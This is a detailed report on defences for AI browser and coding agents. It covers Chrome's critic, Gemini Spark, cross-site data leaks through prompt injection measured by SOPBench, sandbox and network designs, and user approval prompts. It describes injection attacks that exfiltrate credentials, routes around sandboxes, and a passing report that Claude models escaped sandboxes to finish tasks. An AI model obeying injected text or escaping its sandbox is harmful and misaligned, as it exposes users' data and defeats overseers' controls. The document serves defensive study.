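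The best available evidence comes from a similar defence in the Gemini paper. Shi and colleagues tested a "user instruction classifier", a separate model that receives the user's request and Gemini's proposed response but none of the retrieved data. In their test, the user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a meeting invitation, and attackers could adapt to each defence. The best attack on the classifier succeeded 3.0% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight defences. Chrome also uses a form of spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model treats it with suspicion. In the same test, the best attack on spotlighting succeeded 82.4% of the time.

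That is encouraging for the critic, but the test was easy for this kind of defence because a user who wants a summary has no reason to have a passport number written into a calendar event. Shi and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to forward work emails to a work account and an injection substitutes the attacker's address. The classifier may approve this because the user did ask the agent to forward email. CaMeL is better suited to this case because it can check where the address came from.

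Two other weaknesses may carry over to Chrome. An attacker could make the first model propose an action whose text manipulates the second model. This is difficult, but Parker's claim that the web can't poison the critic "directly" doesn't rule it out. The classifier may also reject harmless actions that look unrelated to the request, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. In a browser, each wrong rejection would slow down a legitimate task.

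The critic is therefore probably good at stopping injections that change the task, but much less reliable against those that change a detail within it.

### What Google has disclosed about Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark has more access than Chrome's agent alone, because it can also work with Gmail, Drive and other connected apps, run code on a remote computer, and start tasks on a schedule. When Google announced it in May 2026, the best explanation Willison (2026) could find of how it would handle prompt injection was a passage for enterprise customers. In it, Google said every task runs in a fresh virtual machine and all traffic passes through a gateway with data-loss rules. Google also said the agent never has direct access to the user's credentials. These measures provide a sandbox and some control over outgoing data, but they don't keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the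 actions.

Google said little more in July, when it let Spark use people's logged-in accounts in Chrome. Coimbra and Dsilva mentioned protection against prompt injection in a single clause, and PPC Land pointed out that the announcement gave no technical detail.

Google says in its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* that Spark limits its browsing to the sites and actions relevant to the task, which probably refers to Origin Sets and the critic. Gemini also chooses the sites before a browser task starts and asks the user to review its plan. This sounds like CaMeL, which also plans first, but Spark may already have read emails, files or an open web page written by an attacker before making the plan. Google also doesn't say that Spark has to keep to the plan, and Chrome's design allows an agent to add sites during the task.

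Spark is supposed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending messages, changing the user's data, making purchases or submitting web forms. Google warns that none of its safeguards guarantees protection, and calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". Supervision is hard, however, because Spark is designed to work while its user is away. Google recommends against scheduling sensitive tasks because a user who is offline may not be able to stop an unintended action.

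According to the help page, the remote computer also saves files for later sessions, which seems to conflict with the claim about fresh virtual machines. The enterprise passage may describe a different edition, or Spark may load the saved files onto each new machine. In either case, ordinary users can't assume that the damage from an injection ends with the task. Google warns that an injection could install software that keeps sending data out, and advises users to delete the saved data after sensitive sessions.

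## Do agentic browsers keep one website's data away from another?

The "origin" in Chrome's Agent Origin Sets comes from the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops code on one website from reading another website's data. An agent can carry data from one site to another without breaking the rule, because it reads pages and types into them much as the user would. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington and found that four would let a successful prompt injection get around the policy.

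### How an agent gets around the policy

A web page's origin consists of the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in its address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do a site's addresses with and without "www".

If someone has their bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, code on the malicious site can't read the bank's page, even if the malicious site embeds that page in its own using an iframe. The restriction also applies in reverse, so an advert in an iframe can't read the email around it.

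The same-origin policy restricts websites' code but not the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can move data in the same way, reading a bank's page into its context and later typing part of it into a different site. The browser treats this as ordinary typing, so the policy doesn't apply.

Agents usually take in a page as a screenshot or text, which removes the borders between its parts. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that an advert and the shop's own checkout button both become text, and the model can't reliably tell them apart.

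### Seven browsers, tested by hand

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product. They built test pages on two domains. The main page said that Alice likes cats, and a second page, in an iframe, said that she likes horses. If an agent answered that Alice likes horses, it must have read the iframe.

When an agent failed a test, the researchers repeated the test at least three times in fresh chats. A "yes" in the table means the agent succeeded at least once. A "no" could mean the agent had no access or its model declined.

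| Agent | Reads an iframe from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when asked | Reads passwords shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
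| ChatGPT Atlas, no agent mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Firefox was the most restrictive. Its model received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarize it. Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from other sites, but it couldn't type into any of them. Claude for Chrome had the most power because it is an extension with access to every site, so it could run its own code inside any page, including an iframe from another site.

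The agents in the first four rows could both read another site's iframe and type into the page, which is enough to steal data once a prompt injection succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft only on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary, and the agent copied text from the iframe into a form that the outer page controlled. The attack also worked in reverse, with the iframe stealing data from the page around it. The reverse version is more worrying because sites that hold private data may well display third-party ads, though they generally don't expose that data in iframes on other sites.

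The researchers found no working injection for the other three, Claude, Comet and Gemini. All three refused to follow a simple instruction on a test page, though the researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated one. But in June 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, reported that all six AI browsers and extensions it tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, had copied test credentials from a GitHub repository and given them to an attacker. LayerX says OpenAI has fixed the flaw and Anthropic's patch failed.

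OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Their injection was simplified, but the objection doesn't address how much the agent could reach. Perplexity also declined the report, according to the University of Washington, while Brave, Google and Microsoft discussed the findings with the researchers. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Edge was one of the safer browsers in its tests, but the test pages are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

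Chrome's result is surprising because Google had said in December that Chrome hides iframes from sites unrelated to the task. The iframe may have counted as relevant because the user asked about the page, or summaries may not go through the same controls as auto browse.

Information can also cross between sites through an agent's memory. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on earlier chats when answering questions in a new tab. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from pages used throughout the experiment. A phishing page could exploit this without a prompt injection. If the agent simply visited the page, it could pick up a false phone number for the user's bank, which it might repeat weeks later with no record of where it came from.

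### Trail of Bits' proposal to extend the policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for browser designs that track or limit the flow of data between origins. A security company had proposed a specific rule in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* starts from a threat model with four trust zones:

- The chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state.
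- Third-party servers, chiefly the one that runs the model.
- Browsing origins, meaning the individual websites and the user's private data on each.
- The external network, which includes attackers' sites and files.

Every tool the agent uses moves data between zones. The company sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

| Class | Where data moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat | A malicious PDF changes the agent's answer |
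| Context in | From a website into the chat | The agent reads a page from the user's account |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into a website or the browser's records | The agent signs the user in to an account |
| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains private text |

Injection, context in and context out together make up Willison's lethal trifecta. Reverse context in covers attacks that alter the user's accounts or browser. In one demonstration, a web page made the agent silently sign the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Trail of Bits attacked several real products but doesn't name them because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

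Its main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat, and the length of the list would determine what the agent could do next:

- With no origins listed, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- With one, it can send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

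This would be a deterministic control, but it seems flexible only for tasks that stay on one site. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the shirt that Priya recommended by email. Once the agent has read her message, the mail site is on the list and the agent can't open the shop. If it starts at the shop, it can't open the mailbox. It couldn't compare prices at two shops either. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible, though it also says the idea needs more research.

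As a short-term measure, the company suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, much like logged-out mode. It concedes that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these products.

### How often do agents leak data between sites?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed what agents could reach, but they didn't measure how often an attack would work. Wang, Chen and colleagues from Duke, Stanford and UC Berkeley measured this in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026). They built a benchmark called SOPBench from imitation websites with invented personal data.

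In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on a private page, such as a bank account, and the details stay in the agent's context. The user then gives it a harmless task on another site, such as replying to a comment on GitHub, where an attacker has planted instructions. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the private data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

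The researchers ran Atlas and Comet by hand, three times for each of the 50 combinations of ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction a few months earlier, so fitting the injection to the page probably makes a large difference.

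How often Atlas leaked data also depended on the destination. It leaked data into Google Forms in 29 of 30 runs and into GitHub in 12 of 30. A request for personal details may look normal in a form, because forms exist to collect information and the attacker wrote the entire form.

The team also tested three open-source agents and used software to refine the attacks. For one agent, the refinement doubled the success rate for moving airline data to Reddit, from 42% to 84%.

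One of the open-source agents, BrowserOS, leaked data even without an attacker. The user asked it to summarize a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. When the page contained an iframe with private data from another site, the summary included that data every time. The agent arguably did what the user asked, but this let the outer site read text that the same-origin policy would have blocked. BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other without an attack.

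### Asking before data crosses

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes something new, the model identifies which earlier pages the text came from, and the text inherits their labels. Before the agent types into a site, the software compares the labels with that site's origin and prompts the user to approve any mismatch.

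Violations on SOPBench fell to zero, but that count excludes any transfer the user approved, even without reading what they were approving. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer.

The labels also depend on a model's judgement. FIDES avoids this by counting the whole conversation as an influence. Wang and colleagues rejected that approach because it would cause too many false alarms. With the stronger models they tried, the inferred labels closely matched labels assigned by people. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling raised the violation rate only slightly, though the team acknowledges that more effective attacks may be possible.

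SOPGuard did much worse when Zverev and colleagues compared it with their own system, SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Their tests made the same worst-case assumption as the Flowsh tests, that the attacker dictates the model's output. They also included attacks that SOPGuard was never meant to stop, such as one that posts the user's private account details in a public comment on the same site. No data crosses between origins in that attack, so SOPGuard has nothing to flag. Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar problem on Instagram, where a malicious direct message could make an agent leak the user's contacts through Instagram's own chat.

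An element's origin also doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Many sites run scripts from other companies, and the browser treats whatever those scripts add to the page as the site's own content. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that browsers attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Hiding unrelated iframes, as Chrome does, wouldn't catch any of these elements. Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so an advert's text can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one, and the attacks that got past INTACT's could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks and doesn't address attacks that span several pages.

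All these defences assume that the browser protects the agent itself. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. They found that in all nine, a page that had already exploited a browser bug could send its own commands to the agent.

The product results are already dated. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still testing. OpenAI has since closed Atlas, and its newer models resist injections much better than GPT-5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested. All 150 of their runs contained an attack, so the 99 leaks they recorded don't show how often ordinary users lose data this way.

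Keeping each site's data separate will probably still conflict with useful work after these results are out of date. Of the 56 ordinary tasks that Zverev and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, 22 require data to move between sites. They give the example of a user who wants laptop specifications from several shops in one note-taking app. Trail of Bits' rule would forbid that task. SOPGuard would allow it, but would interrupt the user to get approval for a transfer they had just requested.

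## How do coding and desktop agents use sandboxes and network limits?

A coding agent works mainly by running commands, which must go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server. The operating system can block these requests regardless of what the model has read. Coding agents are therefore much easier to confine than browser agents, and vendors have shipped far more isolation for them. By late 2026, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly the Copilot coding agent) and the code editor Cursor all restricted the agent's commands by default. In Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, users had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

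### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The lightest boundary is an operating-system sandbox. It relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to read or write files and open connections. On a Mac, the agent's software starts each command under Apple's Seatbelt framework with a profile listing what the command may do, and the kernel blocks everything else. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap limits which parts of the computer the command can see, and many products add a filter called seccomp that blocks kinds of requests the command shouldn't need.

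These limits also apply to any program that the command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that when Codex runs a project's tests, for example, the test runner inherits the same limits. Malicious code hidden in a test therefore can't escape just by launching another program.

A container gives a program its own set of files but normally shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let the program escape. gVisor, a tool for hardening containers, intercepts the program's requests to the kernel and handles them in its own separate kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system. It offers the strongest separation of the three, but it takes longer to start and gives the vendor more to maintain.

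### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make a coding agent steal the user's cloud credentials. A sandbox that limits only network access stops the agent from sending the credentials immediately, but the agent could still change a file that the computer runs at startup, which would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. If the sandbox limits only file access, the agent can send the project's source code anywhere, along with any passwords stored in it.

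Most of these products restrict writing much more than reading. Claude Code's and Cursor's sandboxes both allow reads by default. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, the default setting always lets the agent read the folder where developers usually keep the keys for logging in to servers. Preventing theft then depends almost entirely on the network limit. Cursor added a stricter option in October 2026 that requires the user's approval before the agent reads outside the project, and Codex lets users make particular files unreadable.

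On a Mac, Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile limits writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and open network access, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. This should prevent a mistaken command from wiping the user's photos, but it would do almost nothing to stop a prompt injection from stealing credentials. Google also offers stricter profiles, including one that restricts reads and sends network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can filter it.

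### Anthropic's three designs

Willison (2026) often complains that vendors don't document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them. He made an exception for Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, which covers three products, each with a different boundary.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last only for that session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. A prompt injection can do little damage there, but Claude can't do much for the user either, since it has no lasting workspace. Most of Anthropic's security work before launch went into protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another.

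Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and shell. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users grew tired of the permission prompts within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands that write only inside the workspace and don't use the network now mostly run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

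The 84% figure is good evidence that isolation can make an agent more pleasant to use. But the baseline was a product that interrupted people constantly, and the figure doesn't measure how many tasks failed or took longer because of the network rule.

Developers also have to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic's documentation says it covers the shell commands that Claude runs but leaves several other routes outside:

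- Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files.
- MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.
- Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as startup.

For this reason, Anthropic says the built-in sandbox, which is optional, isn't enough on its own for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its open-source sandbox runtime, which was still a beta research preview in November 2026.

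Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic decided they needed an absolute boundary that was always on, so it used a virtual machine. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only a folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete, which limits the harm from a hijacked or careless agent.

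### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic saw this as a security benefit because no program outside the machine could grant Claude an exception. Claude Code has such a program, which decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can cause it to run a command without the sandbox.

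The drawback was that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can still respond when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were hard to audit inside it and broke when it updated. Some had to run on the user's computer anyway because they worked with programs on that computer, such as databases.

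Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the machine still limits the files and network available to any code Claude runs. That seems right for the code, but it's less reassuring about the local MCP servers, which now have much the same access as any other program the user installs. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which servers to allow.

The virtual machine created a second problem that Anthropic hadn't expected. Companies use monitoring software to check employees' computers for signs of attack, and this software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company could reasonably find it harder to approve a strongly isolated agent than a weakly isolated one that its security team can monitor.

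### How the other coding agents compare

The vendors' documentation gives these defaults, with Anthropic's two desktop products included for comparison.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | Default network access | How to widen or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | No | Blocked once the sandbox is on | Approve a command to run outside it |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | Approved domains | Share more folders or add connectors |
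| Codex, local | Yes | Blocked | Approve a request, or choose full access |
| Codex, cloud | Yes | Blocked after setup | Allow internet access for that environment |
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes | GitHub and common package sources | Administrators add sites or turn off the firewall |
| Cursor | Yes, for shell commands when possible | Package managers and common developer sites | A classifier allows a command, or the user selects Run Everything |
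| Gemini CLI | No | Open in the default Mac profile | Approve a request for more access, or leave the sandbox off |

Codex has the strictest defaults in this group. On a developer's own computer, it must get approval to edit files outside the workspace or run a command that needs the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a full-access mode that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI advises against using this mode, which is also called "yolo".

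The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user configured, so it can install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off. An injection that the agent reads in a project file therefore can't expose those secrets, but the source code is still at risk if the user turns on internet access for the second phase.

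Turning on network access for local commands in Codex gives them unrestricted outbound access, even if the user only wants to install one package. Limiting the commands to a list of domains requires a separate feature, which is off by default. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. It requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

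GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers behind a firewall. By default, the firewall lets it download from the package collections for popular programming languages, among other sources. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning is useful because a blocked connection to an unfamiliar site may be the first sign that the agent has read a prompt injection.

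The Copilot cloud agent's firewall covers programs the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare its environment. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and that it isn't "a comprehensive security solution". Organisations gained central control over the firewall in April 2026. But by default, each repository can still decide whether to use it, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

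Cursor has loosened its sandbox restrictions since it introduced sandboxing in version 2.0. According to its announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, commands in the sandbox couldn't access the network and needed the user's approval to run outside it. By default, sandboxed commands can now reach dozens of domains for package managers and language tools. Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended Auto-review mode, in which a classifier examines commands that can't run in the sandbox. If a restriction makes a sandboxed command fail, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the classifier's review.

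Cursor's sandbox is deterministic, but a probabilistic classifier decides which commands can run outside it. An attacker who fools both the agent and the classifier could run a command on the user's computer without a sandbox or an approval request. Cursor's *Run Modes* acknowledges that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked. Codex has a similar automatic reviewer, but by default Codex sends approval requests to the user. Cursor's choice is understandable, because ordinary development requires frequent downloads, and a sandbox that keeps interrupting them will tempt people to select Run Everything.

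Cursor's rules may soon change again. SpaceX, which owns Cursor, renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Grok Build keeps the software that runs Cursor's agent, but *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) described a rebuilt agent architecture.

Gemini CLI offers the widest choice of boundaries, including ordinary containers and gVisor, but the user has to select one. It also has a separate sandbox for individual tools, which Google explains how to turn off without saying whether it is on by default. Gemini CLI has mattered less since 18 June 2026, when people with consumer accounts lost access to it. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs them to its Antigravity products. At launch, Antigravity's sandbox for terminal commands was off by default and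 worked only on Macs, according to DeepakNess in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*. Google may have changed that since.

Smaller vendors can be as strict as OpenAI. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default and blocks their network requests until the user grants permission.

Coding tools are not typical of agents in general. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation for 30 products and found that nine described sandboxing or virtual machines, mostly coding tools and browser agents. Of the 13 enterprise products, seven described guardrails that customers could configure but no sandbox or other containment. The index didn't test any products, so some vendors may have isolation that they haven't documented. Its count also doesn't separate sandboxes that are on by default from those users must enable, which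 probably makes the market look better protected than it is.

### An approved domain is more than a destination

The leak from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service was possible because the malicious file contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork needed access to the service's domain to send requests to the model, but the domain also accepted file uploads from anyone with an account. A rule based only on the destination can't allow one and block the other. For this reason, Anthropic now calls approving a domain a "capability grant".

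A proxy inside the virtual machine now checks that each request to the service carries the session's own credentials. The proxy has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy also blocks certain requests that could make the server fetch data for the attacker.

Other products have the same problem on a larger scale. Cursor's default list of allowed domains includes GitHub, GitLab and a wildcard that covers most of Google's APIs. Developers need these sites to download code and packages, but strangers can open accounts there, and some of the services accept uploads. By Anthropic's reasoning, an agent confined to Cursor's list could still send private code to an attacker.

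Narrower rules help a little. Cursor's rules match only the domain of a web address, while GitHub lets administrators approve a single path on a site, such as one project's packages. But a path doesn't show whose account a request is using, which was the crucial fact in the Cowork leak. Anthropic could write a precise check because it runs the service involved. A coding agent's vendor would need a similar check for each of the dozens of services on its list, most of which belong to other companies.

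Domain rules also have a technical weakness. They match names, and whoever controls a name can change the numerical address it points to, so an approved name could lead to a machine on the user's private network. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that point to private addresses, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox avoids much of this trouble, since the agent can't leak a credential it never has. Codex's two-phase design does this for configured secrets. Anthropic takes a similar approach when it runs Claude Code on its own cloud machines, where a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for the sandbox. A hijacked agent could still misuse those credentials during the session, but it couldn't steal the GitHub token.

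### Code that ran before the user gave trust

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a stranger's repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings file contained a hook with the attacker's command. Claude Code read the file during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and the command ran immediately on the developer's computer.

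This attack didn't need to fool the model. The built-in sandbox probably wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't cover hooks. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the tool wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running a project's settings. The company now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Project settings can still affect isolation after the user trusts a repository. Cursor, for instance, reads sandbox rules from a file in the repository and combines them with the user's own. The repository's file can allow additional network domains and readable paths unless a team administrator has imposed a stricter policy. This helps a company apply one set of rules to a shared project, but a developer who trusts an unfamiliar repository may be letting its author expand what the agent can reach.

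With Claude Code's sandbox on, the network rule would probably have blocked the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but the agent could still have read the employee's cloud credentials unless someone had added a file rule. After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so it could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

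Anthropic concludes that companies should be most suspicious of the parts they build themselves. The virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp held up, while its own network proxy let the files through. This is sensible advice because attackers have been testing the standard tools for much longer, though those tools can still fail. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved, and it warns that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

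### What remains exposed inside the sandbox

A coding agent has to be able to change the project to be useful, so a hijacked agent could insert a weakness or a malicious command into the code. The developer might later run that code outside the sandbox or ship it to customers. OpenAI advises users to work on a separate branch and review the changes before accepting them. This protection depends on the quality of the review, and agents now produce a great deal of code to read.

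Vendors protect the project files most likely to run automatically. Codex makes a project's Git folder and the folders that hold Codex's own settings read-only. Zed blocks writes to the Git folder and doesn't let the agent request an exception, because Git can run commands from that folder outside the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to similar files. On Linux, however, it decides which files to block when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates later in the session.

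Instructions can also outlast a session. Cursor protects its main settings files but leaves the folders for rules, commands and skills writable, whereas Anthropic's runtime blocks writes to Claude's folders for commands and agents in the main project. Writable folders let users ask the agent to improve its own instructions, but they also let an attacker use prompt injection to plant text that the agent will read as guidance in a later session. Anthropic expects this kind of problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions, and says better classifiers will need to check what an agent loads at startup.

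Containers can give a false sense of safety because anything inside a container can reach everything else in it. Developers often give an agent full access inside a container, relying on the container as the boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. This greatly limits its value against prompt injection, which matters most when the content comes from strangers.

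Sandboxes and network limits don't cover connected services, such as a linked email account or company database. Codex always asks for approval before a connected tool takes an action marked as destructive. But the tool's developer decides which actions to mark, so a carelessly written tool could delete records without triggering an approval request.

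## Do confirmation prompts work as a security control?

Before an agent does something that no sandbox covers, such as sending an email from a connected account, most products ask the user to approve it. A confirmation prompt stops an attack only if the user notices that something is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. People catch more attacks when the prompt states the consequence in plain words, but they still miss many.

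### Every step, or only the serious ones

Early versions of Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default but says it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Browser agents prompt users for confirmation less often, since a prompt for every click would make them slower than doing the task by hand. According to OpenAI, Atlas prompted users before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Chrome prompts only for similar actions, sensitive sites and saved passwords.

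Prompts of this second kind mostly cover actions that change something, so they can miss data theft. For example, an agent can leak stolen text by opening a web address that contains it, without making a purchase or sending a message, so Chrome's separate check on addresses is still needed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking.

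Users can't always tell which actions will trigger a prompt. When Michael and Roesner chose the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking, though a draft does little harm.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates don't measure how carefully people read the prompts, because most requests are probably harmless, such as running a project's tests, and a careful user would approve those too. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones will have an approval rate just 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who approves everything.

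To tell whether people review confirmation prompts carefully, researchers need to know how often people approve requests known to be dangerous, compared with harmless ones. Data on how long people look at each request would also help. Real attacks are too rare to supply this data, so researchers have to plant test attacks.

Other usage data is suggestive but has the same weakness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, but users can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

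Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve actions more often than new users but interrupt the agent more. According to Blockchain News, full auto-approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Auto-approving actions and interrupting when needed may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is slowly going off course. It offers much less protection against prompt injection, because a single command can send out a password before anyone interrupts.

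Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the product to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Planting dangerous requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one asking for approval of a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

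That decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Developers may be more careful on their own computers than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with its own alternative. Even so, developers would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did for prompts to stop most attacks.

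People did much better in the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post announcing that the user was travelling only 21% of the time.

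The two studies aren't directly comparable. The unrequested actions in Yan's study were mostly overhelpful rather than malicious, and they made up more than a third of the prompts, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. Still, the difference between the airport call and the public post suggests that people can weigh a consequence when the prompt states it clearly.

Showing fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. In a second group, a model handled the safest actions and left only ten for participants to review, yet they approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But the study took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

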